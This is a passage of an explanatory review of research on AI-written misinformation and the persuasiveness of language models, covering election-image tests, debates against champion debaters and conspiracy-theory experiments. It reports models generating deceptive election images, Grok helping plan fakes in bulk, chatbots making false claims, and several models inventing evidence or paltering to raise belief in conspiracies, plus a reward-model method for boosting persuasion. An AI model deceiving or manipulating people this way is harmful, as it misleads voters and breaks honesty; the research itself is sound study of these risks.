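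People rated 34% of the false items as mostly or completely real, compared with 57% of the true ones. They rated 47% of the AI-written items that way and 44% of the human-written ones. Among the false items, the AI-written versions scored about 0.05 points higher than the human-written ones on a four-point scale. The gap between true and false items was 0.45 points, about nine times as large.

The results for sharing were similar but weaker. People said they would share 34% of the true items and 26% of the false ones. They would share 31% of the AI-written items and 29% of the human-written ones. The pattern was the same in countries bordering Russia or Ukraine as in the rest. Older and better-educated people, and those who did well on a test of careful reasoning, were better at separating true stories from false ones, but whether AI or a person wrote the story made almost no difference in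 any group.

Earlier experiments had disagreed. In one, people judged false posts by GPT-3 to be more accurate than false posts by humans, and in another they judged AI-written falsehoods about COVID-19 to be less accurate. The European study is much larger, with 27,000 people, but it used a small set of stories on one subject, and different headlines might have reversed such a small difference. What people say they would share is also only loosely related to what they do share.

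GPT-4o was also retelling a story that somebody else had chosen, so the experiment measures what AI adds to the wording and the picture. It provides little evidence about whether a model could invent a more effective lie. A short news item also leaves little room for argument. For simple false stories like these, a propagandist who replaced writers with GPT-4o would save most of the writers' wages and fool about as many readers.

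### What the chatbots would and wouldn't do

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested whether popular AI tools would endorse false claims about elections, make fake evidence for those claims, and recognise such fakes. It ran the tests between February and August 2026 and again in October, before the US midterm elections.

In the study, researchers posed as people who sympathised with election conspiracy theories and pressed six chatbots on claims such as rigged voting machines and mass fraud. All six rejected every theory, often while praising the user's patriotism. The chatbots did better than the researchers expected. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, says in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that he had feared chatbots would flatter users by agreeing with them.

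They were less reliable on details. Half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and one in three contained a factual error. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. A mistake like this does little harm in a rebuttal, but a mistake about where or when to vote could stop someone from voting. The theories were also old, and fact-checkers had debunked them many times. A new rumour on election night would be a harder test, though Norden replies that new rumours mostly repeat old themes.

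The same companies' tools made pictures much more readily. In the spring, all six image generators in the test produced deceptive election images, such as a person stuffing a drop box with ballots and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots refused to help plan fakes in bulk, but Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, complied.

In October the team repeated the image tests. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real improvement at only one company, OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered with cartoons instead of the realistic fakes it had sometimes made before. Two others had got worse. Meta AI made an image of a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. Google's Gemini produced more realistic images and no longer added a visible watermark, although an invisible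 one remained, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). The other three had changed little. The tests show that such images are easy to get, but not that many voters saw any, or that a forger with editing software would have done worse.

Voters who ask a chatbot whether a picture is real may get a wrong answer. Most of the chatbots tested failed to recognise fake pictures, including some they had made themselves, and a few invented the event and credited a photographer. In January, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested three chatbots on video for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, with similar results. *AI Fools Itself* reports that the chatbots failed to recognise unwatermarked videos from OpenAI's generator Sora in 78% to 95% of prompts. Specialised algorithms can do much better, at least on faces, so the failure is partly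 due to how companies have built their chatbots.

Since 2 August 2026, a California law has required AI companies to put digital labels in the images their tools generate. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots don't check for these labels. Gemini, the exception in the Brennan Center's tests, read the labels, recognised more of the fakes and told users when it could not be sure. But the law doesn't require a label that every company's tools can read, so an image in which Gemini finds no label may still be synthetic.

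## Are language models more persuasive than people?

Changing someone's mind with an argument is a different task from making a false news story believable. How persuasive models' arguments are compared with people's depends mainly on the format. A single message from a model changes minds about as much as one from a human writer, but in long typed conversations, recent models have been more persuasive than champion debaters.

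### Single messages

The simplest test is to show people a short text in favour of a policy and then ask what they think of it. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of this kind, using messages written by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on subjects such as smoking and gun control. The models' messages shifted attitudes about as much as messages written by people.

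Persuasiveness has grown slowly as models have become larger. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) describes an experiment in which Kobi Hackenburg and others compared single messages from 24 models, the most advanced of which were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Persuasiveness rose roughly with the logarithm of a model's size, so each tenfold increase in size added about as much as the one before. For example, if going from one billion to ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) added half a point, the next half-point would take another ninety billion.

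Tailoring the message doesn't clearly help either. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared a generic message with messages that a model customised to the reader and with exchanges between the model and the reader. Neither approach was clearly more persuasive than the generic message. So for posts and articles, as for false news stories, a model's main advantage to a propagandist is its low cost.

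### Sounding persuasive

Some studies ask people which of two texts is more persuasive but don't measure whether either text changed anyone's mind. Bai and colleagues warn that making people think better of a message does not necessarily change their attitude to its subject.

Judgments of persuasiveness also favour models more than other measures do. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports 192 debates on British politics among 13 computer science students and nine versions of three language models. When 3,234 people read pairs of excerpts and judged which speaker had argued more persuasively, all nine versions of the models ranked above all 13 students. But the debates also had formal rules, under which a speaker lost by conceding the point or withdrawing their own claim. The student who ranked first under those rules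 ranked fifteenth in the readers' judgments.

The formal result doesn't measure only logic, because each model helped decide whether it had conceded and could avoid losing by not conceding. Some of the students also said they were unsure what left-wing and right-wing positions were. The experiment shows that models sound persuasive, but it didn't measure whether readers changed their minds about British politics.

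### Conversations with ordinary people

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person was randomly assigned a side. Some opponents, both human and AI, were told the gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation of the person they were debating. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

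GPT-4 was most persuasive when it had personal facts about its opponent. The odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were then 81.2% higher than in debates between two people. This means that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of comparisons (1.812 ÷ 2.812). Without those facts, the odds were an estimated 21.9% higher, but the plausible range ran from 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human. People who received the personal facts did no better than people who didn't.

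The human opponents were not very persuasive, though, and they had not been paid to win. On average, participants became more attached to the side they had argued, except when they debated GPT-4 and it had personal facts about them.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared human persuaders with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers answered ten questions and earned money for right answers. On each question, a persuader in a chat window argued for one of the two possible answers, which was the wrong one about half the time. The human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. The quiz takers did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

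People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Accuracy rose to 78.0% when a human argued for the right answers and to 82.4% when Claude did. It fell to 62.4% when a human argued for wrong answers and to 55.1% when Claude did. Claude therefore lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, nearly twice the 7.8-point drop caused by humans. This is one of the few experiments in which both a model and paid humans tried to make people believe false things.

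Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. People followed its advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human's on the first question, but the gap narrowed by about a point per question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. Quiz takers who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its later advice 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. There was no such drop when the persuader was human. This loss of trust would protect voters less than quiz takers, because people often know the answer to a trivia question but can seldom check a claim about a budget or a border during a chat.

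The choice of model also matters. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, people followed its advice 62.6% of the time and a human's 59.3% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek still deceived people more often than humans did (34.7% versus 28.2%), but that comparison is weaker because the human results came from the earlier experiment.

### Voters in three countries

The best-known experiments on elections had no human persuaders. Lin, Rand and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). They rated the candidates on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted about six minutes in the American experiment.

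In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, co-author Gabriela Czarnek says in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports much larger shifts in Canada and Poland, of roughly 10 points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles who spoke to a chatbot for the candidate they liked less. Americans had probably already heard most of the arguments about Trump, which may explain the smaller shifts there.

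These points measure how people felt about the candidates. The American conversations seldom changed how anyone planned to vote, and chatbots had little effect on people who already supported the candidate being promoted. The closest human comparison is political advertising in earlier elections, which moved voters about a quarter as much as the American chatbots did, but that figure comes from other researchers' studies of different people.

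The chatbots also spread some misinformation, even though Lin and colleagues had instructed them to stick to facts. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that most of the thousands of claims they checked were accurate, but that in all three countries the chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those for their opponents. Czarnek's explanation is that right-leaning Americans share more misleading content online and the models reproduce the imbalance. Because the false claims were the models' own errors, a campaign could mislead voters this way without meaning to.

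### An average close to zero

Taken together, the research available in the spring of 2025 showed no persuasive advantage for either language models or people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared the two directly, including the debates with GPT-4 and the quiz with Claude. The studies produced 12 results from 17,422 participants.

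The pooled difference was *g* = 0.02 in the models' favour. Hedges' *g* measures a difference in standard deviations, with a slight correction for small samples. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, a *g* of 0.02 is half a point. The plausible range was −0.048 to 0.093. The *p*-value was .530, so if models and people were equally persuasive, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 53% of the time.

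The results being averaged were very different from one another, however. About 76% of the variation between them was more than chance would explain, so in some settings the models were probably ahead and in others behind. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. If seven studies of single messages put models 0.08 standard deviations behind people and five studies of conversations put them 0.16 ahead, the average of all twelve is

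(7 × −0.08 + 5 × 0.16) ÷ 12 = 0.02.

The average would then describe neither kind of study.

Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the kind of model, the format and the subject explained the variation between studies. Each explained little on its own, but together they explained 82% of it. Format had the largest estimated effect, with language models' persuasiveness relative to people 0.494 standard deviations lower in single messages than in conversations. Hölbling and colleagues warn that this combined analysis may be overfitted, which seems right because it uses six adjustable numbers to fit twelve results, and a formula that flexible can match a lot of noise. The analysis also implausibly implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than its successor, GPT-4, other things being equal.

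The studies also make it hard to separate the effect of conversation from the effect of newer models. All the results for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came from single messages, and all those for Claude came from conversations. Only GPT-4 was tested in both formats. Two of the twelve results, on messages promoting vaccination, measured how effective people thought the messages were, not whether the messages changed their minds.

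### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Most of the people in these studies had no particular talent for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the most demanding comparison so far, included some of the best arguers available among its human persuaders. Participants in Britain rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten policy positions, had a typed conversation with a person or a model, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human.

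The human persuaders came from four groups:

- 132 ordinary people, recruited online and paid £12 an hour.
- 87 of the most persuasive people in a tournament, which had started with 1,154 entrants and run to 9,475 conversations.
- 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. Four were world champions.
- 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

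The debaters chose the ten positions, had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research and practised on real participants. The best of them could win £1,000. After they lost to the model, 43 of them came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could argue with the model, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

| Human persuaders | Effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead (points) |
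|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models moved people by about 13 points. The lead over the coached debaters was calculated slightly differently. By that calculation, the same model led by 6.0 points before coaching, so coaching appears to have closed about a third of the gap. The debaters' own improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive human in the study, a coached debater, moved people by 9.9 points. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

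AI's lead over ordinary people may matter more for misinformation than its lead over champions, because influence operations have relied on low-paid writers, who are more like ordinary people. Often the alternative to a conversation with an AI is no conversation at all. At £12 an hour, a 14-minute conversation costs £2.80 in wages, so talking to a million voters would cost £2.8 million. For a campaign that can't afford that, AI adds the full 13 points for every person it engages.

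The models' lead depended on saying far more in less time. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply in a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held a group of models to the debaters' pace and length, that group's lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a plausible range of about 1.7 points either way. Salvi and colleagues had told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which may be why it did no better than people unless it had personal facts to work with.

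The experiment's setup limits how far the result extends. The chat window blocked pasting, so human persuaders could not use prepared material as campaign staff would. In a spoken conversation, neither a person nor a model could deliver 294 words in a second. Participants were also talking to strangers, and a friend or family doctor might persuade them better than the debaters or the models did. They had signed up for paid studies, so they had a reason to read long replies.

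### Asking for money

Participants give up nothing when they change a rating, so Hackenburg and colleagues ran a further experiment with real money. They gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve.

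On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than people in the control group, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. Claude's 14.7 pence advantage over the canvassers arose because the share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher, and donors gave 12.9 pence more on average.

The experiment shows that a model's advantage can extend from opinions to actions. But it is easy to give away a pound one has just received, and few people object to Save the Children. Professional canvassers are also presumably less effective when they have to type. The result is weak evidence about whether a model could get people to vote for a candidate they dislike or to refuse a vaccine.

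### Why both findings can be right

The average difference of zero in Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis is compatible with the models' clear win over champions in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, because the two covered different models and formats. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and more than half of their results came from single messages. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only long conversations, mostly with models that did not exist when the meta-analysis was done. Together, the results suggest that models had no general advantage over people up to early 2025, but now have one in typed conversation when the length of their replies isn't limited.

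Some direct evidence suggests that the models' age matters. Nearly half the participants in the meta-analysis came from one study by Chen, Kalla, Le and others, in which an older Claude model was about as persuasive as human campaign videos. In August 2025 Chen and colleagues ran a very similar experiment with newer models, measuring support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Conversations with four of them raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The comparison is uneven because the video lasted a minute at most and couldn't answer anyone, but the same was true in the earlier study, where the model did no better than the videos.

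In November 2025 they compared four models that were then among the most advanced, this time with no human persuaders. Each model argued against the view that the participant already held, on either college fees or a $15 minimum wage. Averaged over both subjects, these were the increases in the share of people taking the model's side:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5: 18.7 percentage points
- GPT-5: 15.6 points
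- Gemini 3: 14.7 points
- Grok 4: 11.8 points

These averages are imprecise, and Claude's could plausibly be about 10 points higher or lower. The models ranked in the same order on both subjects, though, and on the minimum wage, where the estimates are much more precise, Claude moved people 16.7 points and Grok 10.7. The models also moved people further towards the Democratic position than towards the Republican one, as the Harris chatbot had done in the American election experiment. That could reflect the models or the people they were talking to, because everyone heard the case they had started out against, so the two cases went to different groups.

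Chen and colleagues attribute the newer models' success to gains in general ability, but their ranking only loosely fits this explanation. Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four models, even though at its release in July 2025 it scored about twice as high on a difficult test of expert knowledge as OpenAI's o3 had three months earlier.

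## What makes a model persuasive, and does it have to tell the truth?

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, is the largest attempt to explain why some models are more persuasive than others. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue for positions on 707 British political issues. They varied the models' size, training and instructions, and how much each model knew about the person it was talking to. Hackenburg also led the later contest with champion debaters.

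The participants, adults in the United Kingdom, rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with a model, and then rated their agreement again. They could stop after the second exchange and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The effects below are differences from a control group that had no such conversation.

Judging by accounts on the recruitment site, 42,357 different people took part in the study's three experiments. The paper's abstract and the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* both give the number of participants as 76,977. That figure is the sum of the three experiments' participants (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812), so it counts people once for each experiment they joined. The overlap hardly affects the results, because each experiment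 assigned people to groups afresh.

Talking to a model changed people's opinions more than reading a message it wrote. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than a 200-word message from it, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points. The smaller study by Argyle and colleagues had found no clear difference between the two.

### Size and training

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the computation used to train it. Each tenfold increase shifted people's views by about 1.6 points more. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, shifted them by 1.2 points, and a model with 405 billion shifted them by 8.7.

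Among commercial models, size was a poor predictor of persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although both are probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (8.6). Those two versions are thought to be the same size and to differ only in their post-training, the further training a developer gives a base model. Compared directly, they were 3.5 points apart. If each tenfold increase in computation adds 1.6 points, a developer would need about 160 times as much computation to get the same gain from size alone. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its post-training, so outsiders can't tell which change made the newer version more persuasive.

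Hackenburg and colleagues also tried post-training aimed specifically at persuasion. Teaching models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment had no detectable effect. A "reward model" worked better:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, along with how far that person's opinion moved.
2. They trained another copy of GPT-4o, the reward model, to predict that movement from the conversation so far.
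3. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies. The reward model scored them all, and the person saw only the one with the highest score.

This method discards the persuading model's weaker drafts without changing the model. If the persuasiveness of drafts follows a bell curve, the best of 12 will on average be 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of 20 will be 1.9 better. An imperfect judge achieves only part of that gain, and the gain is small if the drafts are all alike. The method added 2.3 points to the open Llama models but only 0.6 to commercial ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this is because the commercial models' replies are more consistent.

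Using a second model to choose its replies made the smallest Llama model tested, with 8 billion parameters, 51% more persuasive, raising its score from 5.9 points to 9.0. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 8.6 in the same experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with few resources could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on commercial models. That is plausible, but the model choosing the replies was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service. An open model might be able to choose the replies too, but the experiment doesn't show that. A propagandist would also need thousands of recorded conversations to train the model that chooses replies.

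### Knowing the person

Microtargeting became notorious after widely publicised claims that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used it in the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American presidential election. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of using personal information. They put people's starting opinions and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations that came with personal details such as age, education and party, and gave those details to the reward model.

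On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, an increase of about 5%. The plausible range was 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added as much as a full point.

Personalisation can help a lot only if people differ greatly in which arguments persuade them. Suppose one argument moves younger people by 9 points and older people by 8, and another does the reverse. If half the audience is young, sending everyone the same argument moves the average person by 8.5 points, and perfect targeting moves them by 9. Targeting would double the effect only if each argument had no effect on the other group. People also tell a model a lot about themselves during a conversation, so a file of personal details may add little.

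Earlier research was divided on AI microtargeting. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) were among those who stressed its power and danger, while Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) were among those who found limited or no evidence of an effect. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that messages tailored to personality or values can be more persuasive than generic ones, but that large studies have found little gain over a strong generic prompt. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from what the tailored messages were compared with.

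*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) nevertheless describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive, citing Salvi and colleagues' debates. But the 81.2% figure it relies on compares GPT-4 given personal facts with human opponents, not with GPT-4 lacking those facts. The debate results imply that the facts raised GPT-4's odds of persuading by about 49% (1.812 ÷ 1.219), and that estimate is very imprecise.

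Fears about microtargeting therefore look exaggerated, at least for the kinds of data researchers have tried. But half a point could still matter in a close election, and neither experiment gave a model months of someone's private conversations, which a chatbot company might hold.

### Packing in the facts

The models' instructions mattered much more than personal data. Some models were told only to be as persuasive as they could, and others were also told to use a particular strategy. Across the three experiments, telling models to supply facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, or 27%. The third experiment, which used only commercial models, shows the pattern most clearly:

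| Strategy | Checkable claims per conversation | Effect compared with the basic instruction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | 21.8 | +2.8 |
| Use any of the strategies | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Basic instruction only | 4.3 | 0 |
| Tell stories | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Say that others agree | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | 2.1 | −1.8 |
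| Draw out the person's views before arguing | 2.4 | −3.5 |

Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of checkable claims in a conversation its information density. Across strategies and experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all conditions, and for 75% among commercial models. The researchers used GPT-4o to count the claims, but they found the same pattern when they used people's ratings of how much they had learned.

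However, the number of claims is only loosely related to persuasiveness. Models that told people others agreed with the position made nearly three times as many claims as models with the basic instruction, yet were slightly less persuasive. If each claim added 0.3 points, the 17 or so extra claims in the top row would have added about 5 points, but the actual gain was 2.8. The researchers also randomly assigned the strategies, not the number of claims, and a strategy changes much else about a conversation.

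Other experiments support the idea that information accounts for much of AI's persuasiveness. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a model argued people out of conspiracy theories. Forbidding it to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments reduced the effect by about 7 points, while letting it present facts without trying to persuade made no detectable difference. In the contest with champion debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that human persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, so confident language didn't explain its lead.

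The strongest contrary evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who gave the same instruction about facts and evidence to newer models. In their November 2025 experiment, the instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0, with no overall gain. Conversations that relied more on sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Persuasion was most strongly associated with calls to action, such as urging someone to contact their state representative. But models may make such requests mainly when the person already seems to be changing their mind, so the requests may not cause the persuasion.

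Chen and colleagues rated how prominent evidence was on a five-point scale rather than counting claims, so their result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one. Their models also wrote about 750 words in a typical conversation, and may have included plenty of facts without being told to. Information density is still the best general explanation for the results up to early 2025, but telling a newer model to use more facts can backfire.

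### What happens to accuracy

Models that make more claims can also make more false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted claims rated above 50 as accurate, and 81% met that threshold.

Accuracy usually fell when persuasion rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its predecessor, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The reward model made the Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive and 2.2 percentage points less accurate. Imitating successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, with no detectable gain in persuasion.

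Asking models for facts also led to more falsehoods. When told to supply evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The same instruction lowered accuracy by only 5 percentage points for the older GPT-4o but by 28 for Grok 3, and it made them more persuasive by 1.9 and 2.8 points respectively. A company that cares about accuracy can evidently keep most of the gain in persuasiveness while losing much less accuracy.

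Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, training, instructions and personal data. Such a system would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and it would move those who started out opposed by 26.1. Without being asked to lie, it would make about seven inaccurate claims per conversation (30% of 22.5 claims), compared with about one in the average conversation (16% of 5.6).

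### Do the false claims persuade?

These results have two possible explanations. False claims could be more persuasive than true ones, perhaps because a model can invent evidence that fits its argument exactly. Or the falsehoods could be a by-product of quantity, because a model producing 25 factual claims in a few minutes runs out of good ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues found more support for the by-product explanation. They told the largest Llama model either to use made-up information or to use only facts and evidence. The version told to make things up was 0.7 points less persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too little to make much difference even if lies were very effective.

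Their comparison across all the conditions is more informative. In the third experiment, each extra accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and each extra inaccurate claim with only about 0.01 points more. In the second experiment, the figures were 0.49 and 0.14, although chance could explain that gap. Conditions with more false claims also differed in other ways, so these results don't prove that people noticed the falsehoods, but they do make it unlikely that false claims were what made the models persuasive.

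*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also reports a modest advantage for the truth. Models succeeded in 81% of conversations when they argued for a true answer and 71% when they argued for a false one. The gap was 22 percentage points in people's first trials and 3 points in their final ones, and the 3-point gap could be due to chance.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

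Most positions in the political experiments were matters of opinion, such as whether a tax should rise, and both sides can cite facts. Conspiracy theories are a harder test of whether a model must tell the truth to persuade, because their conclusions are usually false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a model that argued for or against the theory. Afterwards, the researchers told people about any deception and had another model correct the false claims.

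In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version had similar effects in the second experiment, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. The rise and fall did not differ in size by a statistically significant amount in either experiment. People also rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. However, large changes in belief were more common when the model argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

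In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for the conspiracy theories, the share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and it raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. When it argued against them, it lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before.

This happened partly because the model often failed to do as it was told. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to support a theory, it didn't do so, often because it ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. For the overall average to be 4.6, belief must have risen by about 7.8 points in the rest:

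(0.852 × 7.8) + (0.148 × −14.4) ≈ 4.5

By this rough calculation, a little over half of the lost effect came from weaker arguments, and the rest from conversations in which the model did not make its case.

A model can also mislead people while saying mostly true things, as the rise of nearly 8 points shows. It can pick out suspicious details, leave out the context, or put two facts side by side so that they seem connected. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering". It is hard to police because a fact-checker who examines each claim separately will find little wrong. The *Chicago Tribune*'s headline about a doctor who died after a vaccination worked in much the same way.

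The two sets of experiments are reasonably consistent. Plenty of true claims support either side of a debate about tax or immigration, so a model gains little by adding false ones. Far fewer support the idea that the moon landing was faked, so a model arguing for it loses much of its persuasive power if it can't make claims up.

### What newer models do when told to mislead

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues used four of the most advanced models available at the time, with their normal safeguards, and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence:

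| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory (points) | False claims when told to argue for it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused in another 15.6%. The other three models usually complied. Of those three, Claude raised belief the most and had the smallest share of false claims, which again suggests that making more false claims doesn't make a model more persuasive. GPT-5.2's behavior shows that a highly capable model can have a safeguard against such requests, but this protects people only from the models that have one.

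The results may not extend to people with firmer views. Costello and colleagues admitted only people whose belief was between 25 and 75, who are probably easier to persuade than convinced believers or sceptics. Even in this group, hearing the case for a theory rather than the case against it left belief an estimated 17.5 points higher among the least persuadable quarter and 39.1 points higher among the most persuadable. People who trusted AI moved more and frequent users of AI moved less, while age and political views made no reliable difference. A campaign might therefore gain more by choosing whom to talk to than by tailoring its messages.

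People were also more cautious in public than in private. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to publish it, although nobody did. After they heard the case against the theory, the proportion willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22.2. After they heard the case for it from Claude or Grok, the proportion willing to post in its favour rose by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance, even though belief had risen by more than 20.

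## Do the effects last, and do they change what people do?

Nearly all experiments on AI persuasion question people within minutes of the conversation, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field. How long an effect must last to cause harm depends on the kind of harm. Anger that fades within days can still lead to a riot, but a campaign that talks to voters in September needs the effect to last until November, and trust in courts or newspapers takes years to wear away.

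### What is left after a month

The few follow-ups suggest that around half of the effect on political opinions, and often more, disappears within about a month. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested the older Claude model that did no better than human campaign videos. Conversations with it raised support by about 13 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay lower college fees, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. In a side experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot that praised social media moved opinions by 0.168 SD compared with one that gave a balanced view, and 0.101 SD remained three weeks later.

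| Experiment | What the AI tried to change | Delay | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Views of social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 19-model study (GPT-4o only) | Views on British politics | 1 month | 36–42% |
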